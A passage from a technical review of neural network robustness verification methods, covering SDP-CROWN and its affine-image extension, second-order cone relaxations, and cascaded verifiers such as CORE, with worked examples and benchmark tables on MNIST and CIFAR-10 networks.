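Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on nine networks with small Lipschitz constants. They trained each network normally, then trained a new copy to reproduce its outputs while keeping the spectral norms small. The product of the norms was between $0.79$ and $1.53$ for eight of the copies and $5.13$ for the largest, the CIFAR-10 network ConvLarge. SDP-CROWN builds its balls from these norms, so the networks were not trained independently of the method.

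The retraining also seems to have reduced accuracy. The MNIST network ConvSmall classifies 87.5% of clean images correctly, while a normally trained network with the same layers reaches 98.5%.

The table gives verified accuracy on the first 200 test images. α-CROWN is bound propagation with optimised slopes, and BICCOS adds branch-and-bound and cuts. For LipSDP, the table shows the best variant tested, and a dash means the computation took too long.

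| Network and radius | PGD upper bound | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Product of norms | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, $\rho=1$ | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 38% | 29% | 30.5% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, $\rho=0.3$ | 84.5% | 81.5% | 0% | 17% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge, $\rho=0.3$ | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, $\rho=24/255$ | 55.5% | 49% | 7.5% | 20% | 39% | 39% |
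| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, $\rho=24/255$ | 59.5% | 49.5% | 0% | 3% | 33% | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, $\rho=24/255$ | 47% | 42.5% | 24.5% | 36% | 36.5% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, $\rho=24/255$ | 52.5% | 43.5% | 6% | 18% | 33% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, $\rho=24/255$ | 50.5% | 46% | 22.5% | 31.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, $\rho=8/255$ | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | – |

ConvLarge for CIFAR-10 has about 65,000 neurons, far more than a direct semidefinite solver can handle. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images, nine percentage points below the PGD upper bound, and took 73 seconds per image. BICCOS certified 6% and took almost four times as long.

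However, much of SDP-CROWN's lead over bound propagation comes from the training. The plain product of norms certified 47.5% on the same network and took 1.2 seconds for the whole test. On the MNIST networks ConvSmall and ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN was only 4 and 2.5 points ahead of the product. LipSDP gained at most two points over the product on any network, probably because the training had already made the product fairly tight.

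The MNIST MLP, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, is small enough for a direct semidefinite program. Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver certified 53% of its images in 0.3 hours each, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each. β-CROWN certified 36% and GCP-CROWN 41%, both more than SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN treats the layers one at a time and describes each by a ball, so it loses most of the links between specific neurons that the full program keeps. At this radius, that loss accounts for the gap of about 20 percentage points between SDP-CROWN and the low-rank solver.

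### Two sources of looseness on other networks

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) extends SDP-CROWN to networks without Lipschitz training and distinguishes two ways in which it loses tightness on these networks.

Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of possible pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, which is usually tilted relative to the axes. Take the matrix

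$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\1.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and the unit ball as the input set. The pre-activations fill a tilted ellipse with half-widths $1.618$ and $0.618$. The ball that SDP-CROWN puts around it has radius $1.618$, so it is over two and a half times too wide in the narrow direction. The 2025 paper also describes a version that uses ellipsoids aligned with the axes, which fit better but still cannot tilt.

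The true minimum of $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ on this ellipse is $-2$. With slopes of $-\tfrac12$, the ball gives a lower bound of $-2.14$, and the best-fitting aligned ellipse of the kind the method uses gives $-2.04$. The loss is small here because the matrix stretches its two main directions by similar amounts. The loss grows with the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and Lipschitz training limits only the largest.

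Functional loss comes from the linear bound. The original SDP-CROWN uses the slope that α-CROWN computed for the box. This doesn't loosen the bound for a ball centred at zero, but it can for other centres. For example, if $z$ lies in the ball of radius 1 around $(-0.5,\,0)$, the true minimum of the same quantity is $-1$, at $z=(-0.5,\,1)$. The triangles' upper lines have slopes $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$ and give a bound of $-1.31$. Recomputing the offset for these slopes improves the bound to $-1.12$, the best they allow. With the slope set to zero, the formula gives an offset of $-1$ at $\lambda=1$, which is exact. The new method therefore optimises the slope $g$ along with the multipliers.

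### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

The new method keeps the weight matrix in the description of the set to avoid the geometric loss. If the previous layer's values lie in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, the pre-activations are $z=\hat z+Aw$, where $w$ is any vector of length at most 1 and $A$ is the weight matrix with its columns rescaled by the ellipsoid's half-widths. Chiu and colleagues call this set an affine image. For an $\ell_2$ ball at the input, the affine image describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly.

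The derivation of the offset hardly changes, except that each neuron now has its own multiplier $\lambda_j$. Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, and let $\sigma$ be a number for which

$$\sigma I-A^\top\Lambda A\;\succeq\;0 .$$

Then $\sum_j\lambda_j(z_j-\hat z_j)^2\le\sigma$ for every $z$ in the set, and the same one-neuron minimisations as before give the offset

$$h=-\tfrac12\Bigl(\sigma+\sum_j\Bigl(\frac{\phi_j^2}{\lambda_j}-\lambda_j\hat z_j^2\Bigr)\Bigr),\qquad \phi_j=\min\{c_j-s_j,\;s_j,\;0\},$$

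where $s_j$ is now $g_j+\lambda_j\hat z_j$.

The full theorem also has multipliers for the neurons' ranges and for an aligned ellipsoid around the pre-activations, so the method can use all three descriptions together.

For the tilted ellipse above, take $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=\tfrac13$. The matrix $A^\top\Lambda A$ is then diagonal with entries 1 and $\tfrac13$, so $\sigma=1$ is enough. With slopes of $-\tfrac12$, both $\phi_j$ are $-\tfrac12$ and the offset is $-\tfrac12(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac34)=-1$. The slopes contribute at worst another $-1$, which gives an exact bound of $-2$.

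The condition on $\sigma$ is hard to enforce. The smallest valid $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top\Lambda A$, a matrix with one row for every value in the previous layer. The matrix changes with the multipliers, so enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a large semidefinite program within every layer. The original SDP-CROWN in effect uses $\sigma=\|A\|_2^2\,\max_j\lambda_j$, which is easy to compute but ignores the directions in which the matrix stretches little.

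### Scaled diagonal dominance

The new method bounds the largest eigenvalue by row sums. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix $M$ exceeds the largest value of

$$M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}|M_{ij}| .$$

For the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, the row sums are 5 and 2, so the bound is 5. The largest eigenvalue is actually $\tfrac12(5+\sqrt{13})\approx4.303$.

Scaling can close this gap. It multiplies each entry $M_{ij}$ by $l_j/l_i$, where $l_i$ is a positive number chosen for each row. This changes the row sums but not the eigenvalues. In the example, with $t=l_2/l_1$, the row sums become $4+t$ and $1+1/t$. A smaller $t$ lowers the first and raises the second, and both equal $4.303$ at $t\approx0.303$. The best scaling therefore gives the largest eigenvalue exactly.

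For larger matrices it may not, because the row sums ignore the signs of the entries. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has a largest eigenvalue of 2, but no scaling brings the bound below 3. Such an overestimate makes $\sigma$ larger than necessary, which lowers the bound on the margin but keeps it valid.

This technique comes from general optimisation. In *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017) gave up some accuracy to handle much larger problems. They replaced semidefinite conditions with diagonal dominance, which leads to linear programs, and with scaled diagonal dominance, which leads to second-order cone programs. Chiu and colleagues adjust the scaling by gradient ascent, together with the slopes and multipliers, so they don't need a solver for either kind of program.

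Row sums suit convolutional layers because most entries of $A^\top\Lambda A$ are zero. The entry for two inputs can be non-zero only if some window of the convolution contains both. With $4\times4$ windows, an input can have non-zero entries only with positions in the $7\times7$ area around it. The program computes only these entries, on a GPU.

The method also works inside branch-and-bound, where it replaces the usual bound calculation in α,β-CROWN. Each split still adds a multiplier. To save time, the verifier fixes the multipliers and scaling of the affine image before the first split, so it computes the row sums only once.

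### Results without Lipschitz training

Chiu and colleagues tested five networks from other groups' earlier papers. The products of the networks' norms range from 325 to 1,132. At a product of 1,132 and a radius of $0.15$, the Lipschitz test would require a clean margin of about 240. The plain product certified no images on any of the five networks. "NOR" stands for normal training and "ADV" or "Adv" for adversarial training.

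| Network and radius | PGD upper bound | New method with branch-and-bound | New method | Original SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, $\rho=0.15$ | 98% | 86.5% | 69% | 42% | 30.5% | 3% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, $\rho=0.25$ | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 33% | 3.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, $\rho=8/255$ | 75.5% | 61.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 25% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, $\rho=32/255$ | 63.5% | 49% | 39.5% | 9% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
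| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, $\rho=32/255$ | 53% | 42% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

On CNN-A-Adv, the original SDP-CROWN certified fewer images than BICCOS, even in the extended version that includes the neurons' ranges. The new method certified more than four times as many as the original. It averaged 25 seconds per image, or 49 with branch-and-bound, while BICCOS averaged 123. All the branch-and-bound methods had a time limit of 150 seconds.

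With branch-and-bound, the gap to the PGD upper bound is 2 points on the adversarially trained MNIST network but 11 to 14.5 points on the other four. Some of the remaining looseness may come from the later layers, because the experiments used the affine image only for the first layer. Chiu and colleagues also compared the average margin bounds with and without each change. On these networks, freeing the slope, adding the affine image and optimising the scaling each raised the bound, and the advantage over the original grew with the radius.

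These results weaken the case for Lipschitz training, because CNN-A-Adv, which was trained without it, has better clean accuracy and a nearly comparable guarantee. It has the same layers as CNN-A from the 2025 experiments, but classifies 70.5% of clean images correctly, compared with CNN-A's 62%. With the new method and branch-and-bound, its verified accuracy is 49% at a radius of $32/255$, while CNN-A's is 54% at the smaller radius of $24/255$.

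The new method also verified higher accuracy than the original on all nine Lipschitz-trained networks, by 2 to 11.5 percentage points before branch-and-bound. On these networks it used the same balls as the original, without the affine image, so the gain probably comes mostly from the free slope. Verified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network ConvLarge rose from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branch-and-bound. On the MNIST MLP it rose from 32.5% to 44%, and to 49.5% with branch-and-bound.

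The PGD upper bound for the MLP in these experiments was 50.5%, down from 54% in 2025 and below the 53% that the low-rank solver was reported to certify. If both studies used the same network and images, some of the solver's certificates must have been wrong.

All five networks trained without Lipschitz training have fewer than 10,000 neurons, with two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer. Direct semidefinite solvers can handle networks of this size, but the experiments did not include one, so it is unclear how much looser the row-sum bounds are than a solver's. The result for 65,000 neurons still depends on Lipschitz training. Neither paper reports tests on datasets larger than CIFAR-10 or on architectures such as residual networks and Transformers, and the new method supports only ReLUs.

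The $\ell_\infty$ box is also untested. Chiu and colleagues extended their theorem to it, replacing the largest row bound with the sum of the row bounds, but reported no experiments. The gain could be smaller there because an $\ell_\infty$ input set is already a box, which removes the first source of looseness on a ball. But the weight matrix still turns that box into a tilted shape, which bound propagation encloses in a new box when it chooses the lines for the ReLUs.

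## Second-order cone relaxations and cascades of verifiers, 2026

SDP-CROWN's experiments all used the $\ell_2$ ball. For the $\ell_\infty$ box, two 2026 papers by overlapping groups of researchers try other compromises between speed and tightness. The October paper keeps only a small part of the semidefinite program. The February paper runs a fast verifier first and uses the full semidefinite program only where the fast one fails.

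### A linear program with a few products

For an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the matrix of the full semidefinite program has about 826,000 distinct entries. Maleki and colleagues instead start from the triangle linear program and, in their standard setting, add variables for at most 32 products per hidden layer. Up to 16 of these multiply a neuron's output by one of its inputs, up to 8 multiply two outputs of the same layer, and up to 8 multiply two values from the previous layer.

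Each new variable needs constraints that link it to the two values it multiplies. The first kind are the McCormick inequalities, which come from multiplying range limits, as RLT cuts do. Suppose an input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, an output $h$ lies between 0 and $U$, and $P[xh]$ is the variable that stands for their product. The four inequalities are

$$l\,h\le P[xh]\le u\,h,\qquad u\,h+U\,x-u\,U\;\le\;P[xh]\;\le\;l\,h+U\,x-l\,U .$$

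The last one, for example, follows from $(x-l)(U-h)\ge0$. Boyer and colleagues also use McCormick inequalities, to tighten their single program for all rival classes.

The second kind of constraint comes from the semidefinite program. Instead of requiring the whole matrix to be positive semidefinite, Maleki and colleagues require it only of the $2\times2$ block for each chosen pair:

$$\begin{pmatrix}P[x^2]&P[xh]\\P[xh]&P[h^2]\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

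This holds exactly when both squares are non-negative and $P[xh]^2\le P[x^2]\,P[h^2]$. Since $4ab=(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2$, the last condition is the same as

$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix}2P[xh]\\P[x^2]-P[h^2]\end{pmatrix}\right\|_2\;\le\;P[x^2]+P[h^2].$$

A second-order cone constraint requires the length of a vector to be at most the value of a linear expression. It gets its name because the points that satisfy $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le t$ form a cone. Solvers handle many small constraints of this kind much faster than one large semidefinite constraint. The relaxation also requires $P[x^2]\ge x^2$ and $P[h^2]\ge h^2$, which come from the blocks that pair a value with the constant 1.

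The ReLU equation $h^2=hz$ links the square of a neuron's output to the products of that output with the neuron's inputs. The relaxation has no variables for most of these products, so it replaces the sum of the missing ones with a remainder bounded by fixed limits computed from the ranges of the inputs and the output.

### The two-neuron example again

In the example, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$. If the relaxation includes every product, there is no remainder, and the McCormick inequalities give

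$$h_1^2\;\le\;P[h_1^2]\;=\;P[x_1h_1]+P[x_2h_1]\;\le\;h_1+(2+2x_2-h_1)\;=\;2+2x_2 .$$

Similarly, $h_2^2\le2-2x_2$. The two outputs therefore add up to at most $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, and the margin is at least $-0.33$. The relaxation attains this value at $x=(1,0)$. This bound is between the triangle relaxation's $-0.5$ and the full semidefinite program's $0.086$, but because it is negative, it does not certify the input.

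It is weaker than the semidefinite program because it checks values only in pairs. In the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

every $2\times2$ block is positive semidefinite, but the whole matrix has an eigenvalue of $-1$. If its entries were products of three numbers, the first number would equal both the second and the third, while the second and third would have opposite signs. No pair reveals the contradiction.

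### Choosing the pairs

Maleki and colleagues choose the pairs separately for each image and rival class. A CROWN-style backward pass gives each neuron a coefficient $\gamma$ that measures its influence on the margin. The method ranks unstable neurons by $|\gamma|\,(u-l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are now the neuron's pre-activation bounds, and considers only pairs that involve high-ranking neurons or inputs with wide ranges. For a neuron and one of its inputs, the score is

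$$|\gamma|\cdot|\text{weight}|\cdot(\text{width of the input's range})\cdot(\text{largest output}).$$

Adding a pair never loosens the bound, provided the ranges stay the same and the old pairs remain. Any solution that satisfies the constraints for the larger selection also gives a solution for the smaller one if we delete the added pair's product variable and move its contribution into the remainder. This works because the McCormick inequalities already keep the product within the limits used for it in the remainder.

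But an extra pair may not tighten the bound at all. In the two-neuron example, suppose the relaxation includes $x_1h_1$ but not $x_2h_1$. The missing product can be as large as 2, so the ReLU equation only requires $h_1^2\le h_1+2$, which allows the triangle's value of $1.5$. If the relaxation also leaves out $x_2h_2$, the bound stays at $-0.5$.

The cone relaxation is at least as tight as the linear program because it keeps all the linear program's constraints. The semidefinite program is at least as tight as the cone relaxation because every principal submatrix of a positive semidefinite matrix is positive semidefinite. This ordering holds only if all three use the same ranges and the semidefinite program also includes the triangles and McCormick inequalities. The 2018 program from Raghunathan and colleagues lacks the triangles' upper lines, so it can be looser than the linear program.

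### Three relaxations on one network

Maleki and colleagues compared the three relaxations on Grad-NN, a 2018 MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, at $\epsilon=0.1$. The linear relaxation certified 12.31% of images, the cone relaxation 52.31%, and the 2018 semidefinite program 86.15%. PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 90.00%. The smallest test set that fits all four percentages has 130 images, which would make the counts 16, 68, 112 and 117.

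The cone relaxation took 0.31 minutes per image, while the semidefinite program took 328.98 minutes, about a thousand times as long. At these rates, 130 images take about 40 minutes with the cone relaxation and 30 days with the semidefinite program.

It is unclear how much of the 40-point gain over the linear relaxation comes from the added products. If each product variable is set to the product of its two values in a solution of the linear program, all the McCormick inequalities and $2\times2$ blocks hold, so only a ReLU equation could exclude that solution. For a neuron with no selected input product, the remainder allows any square up to $U^2$, which $h^2$ never exceeds, so the neuron keeps its whole triangle. With 16 input products, at most 16 of the 500 neurons can lose any part of it, and each of these still has nearly all of its 784 products in the remainder.

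If this experiment used the standard setting, most of the gain probably has another cause. The linear results come from a PyTorch version of Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which may use their fast backward pass, whereas a commercial solver fully optimised the cone programs. On the same network, Dathathri and colleagues certified 39.5% of 500 images with a linear program.

The cone relaxation also certified many more images than the linear relaxation on other networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.01$, it certified 86.67% of images, while the linear relaxation certified none. On a CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon=0.001$, it certified 41.02% and the linear relaxation 2.00%. On a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers, the cone relaxation certified 60% at $\epsilon=0.1$. This is surprisingly high, because only 18.3% of images survived PGD at the same $\epsilon$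 on Wong and Kolter's normally trained MNIST network, and 46.6% survived at $\epsilon=0.05$ on the one that Dathathri and colleagues tested.

Maleki and colleagues did not run α,β-CROWN on Grad-NN, but earlier results suggest that splitting cases certifies more images on that network than the cone relaxation does. β-CROWN certified 76% of images in 65 seconds each, and the exact verifier from Tjeng and colleagues certified 69% in 312 seconds. The cone relaxation was faster, at 19 seconds on a six-core processor, but certified only 52%.

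### Networks with certified training

Maleki and colleagues compared the cone relaxation with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks with certified training, using 300 MNIST images or 200 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows some of the results.

| Training method and dataset | Training $\epsilon$ | Test $\epsilon$ | Cone relaxation | α,β-CROWN | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.33% | 93.67% | 94.67% |
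| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 69.67% | 70.00% | 72.33% |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 51.00% | 48.33% | 51.33% |
| CROWN-IBP, MNIST | 0.1 | 0.15 | 8.00% | out of memory | 32.00% |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 39.50% | 39.50% | 39.50% |
| DeepPoly, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 36.50% | 35.50% | 38.00% |

α,β-CROWN finished in 18 comparisons. The cone relaxation certified more images in 14 of them, the same number in three and fewer in one. The largest difference was 2.67 percentage points, or eight images. Both methods were usually close to the PGD upper bound, so a tighter relaxation had little left to prove.

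α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, so it can certify fewer images than an incomplete one only if it stops early. It was limited to 120 seconds per property, 10,000 cases, and an older GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. On two MNIST networks trained at $\epsilon=0.1$ and tested at $0.15$, it ran out of memory even with smaller batches. The cone relaxation finished because its size is fixed in advance, but it certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of images, while 32% and 34% survived PGD. Maleki and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN might finish with more memory or different settings. The two methods took about the same time on MNIST, at 43 and 40 seconds per image, but on CIFAR-10 the cone relaxation took 305 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 120.

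### Cascades of whole images

The second compromise changes when the verifier uses each relaxation but leaves the relaxations themselves unchanged. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) arranges verifiers from fastest to slowest. Each image moves to the next verifier only if the current one cannot certify it, because one certificate is enough to show that the image is safe.

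Tjeng and colleagues had already used this idea to compute pre-activation bounds. On one convolutional network, it cut the average verification time from 7.8 seconds to 3.5.

A cascade certifies every image that its last verifier could certify alone, because each such image either reaches that verifier or already has a proof from an earlier one. The earlier proofs are equally valid, since every verifier in the cascade is sound. A cascade can also certify more images than its best member, because the 2018 semidefinite program sometimes fails where a linear bound succeeds.

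The cost depends on how many images reach the slow verifiers. If verifier $k$ takes time $T_k$ and the first $k$ verifiers together certify a share $p_k$ of the images, the average time per image is

$$T_1+(1-p_1)\,T_2+(1-p_2)\,T_3+\cdots$$

On Grad-NN at $\epsilon=0.1$, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues found that the linear relaxation certified 42% of images and the semidefinite program certified 88%. Running the linear relaxation first, and the semidefinite program only on the images left uncertified, cut the average time by 42%, from 328.98 minutes to 190.8. At $\epsilon=0.15$, the linear relaxation certified 14% of images, and the time saved fell to 14%.

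These times were probably calculated rather than measured, because 190.8 is 58% of 328.98. The calculation assumes that images which fail the first stage take as long as the average image in the second, although they may be harder. The accuracies are also uncertain. The semidefinite program has the same accuracy and running time for Grad-NN and LP-NN at all four perturbation sizes, which is unlikely for two different networks. The linear relaxation certifies 14% of images on Grad-NN even at $\epsilon=0.25$, whereas in the October paper it certifies none at $0.12$.

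Maleki, Adibi and colleagues also divide the semidefinite program into stages, which they call stepwise relaxation. The first stage leaves out several of the ReLU constraints, the second restores the constraint that ReLU outputs are nonnegative, and the third is the full program. A fast version skips stages that barely improve the bound. On Grad-NN at $\epsilon=0.1$, the stepwise method took 231 minutes per image and the fast version took 192, and both matched the full program's accuracy of 88%. But the second stage alone also certified 88%, in 152 minutes, so using only that stage would have been faster than either.

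An extra stage saves time only if it certifies enough images to make up for the time it takes. At $\epsilon=0.25$, the first stage took 18 minutes and certified no images. A cascade of the linear relaxation and all three stages took 177 minutes per image, compared with 156 for the full semidefinite program alone.

### CORE: cascades of single classes

In a ten-class dataset, often only a few of the nine rival classes are difficult to rule out. If the fast verifier succeeds on eight and fails on the ninth, the original cascade may send all nine to the slow verifier. In the October paper, Maleki and colleagues introduced class-optimized robust evaluation (CORE), which applies the cascade to each class separately. It tries the linear relaxation first, then the cone relaxation, then the semidefinite program, and moves to the next class as soon as one of them succeeds. If the semidefinite program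 fails on a class, CORE stops working on that image, because the proof must rule out every rival class.

CORE keeps every certificate of the last verifier for the same reason as before. It can also combine proofs from different verifiers to certify an image that none of them could certify alone.

The table shows the results on Grad-NN at $\epsilon=0.1$. All the methods certified 86.15% of images.

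| Method | Minutes per image | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program alone | 328.98 | – |
| Linear, then fast stepwise semidefinite, by image | 168.33 | 48.83% |
| Cone, then fast stepwise semidefinite, by image | 91.86 | 72.08% |
| CORE | 70.61 | 78.54% |
| CORE with fast stepwise semidefinite | 45.06 | 86.30% |

The full semidefinite program takes about 37 minutes per class, so CORE's 70.61 minutes correspond to about two such programs per image instead of nine. Escalating whole images from the cone relaxation to the full program would take about 157 minutes by the cost formula, so working class by class saves more than half the time.

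Most of the remaining time goes to the semidefinite program. If the test set had 130 images, the cone relaxation left 62 uncertified, and each needs at least one semidefinite program. Even if CORE needed only one per image, the full program would bring the average to about 17 minutes per image. Running an attack before the last stage could save some of this time, since PGD had already broken 13 of the 18 images that the semidefinite program failed to certify.

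A faster solver might save more time. Dathathri and colleagues' first-order method took at most about 15 minutes per instance on a GPU and certified nearly the same share of images on Grad-NN without a cascade.
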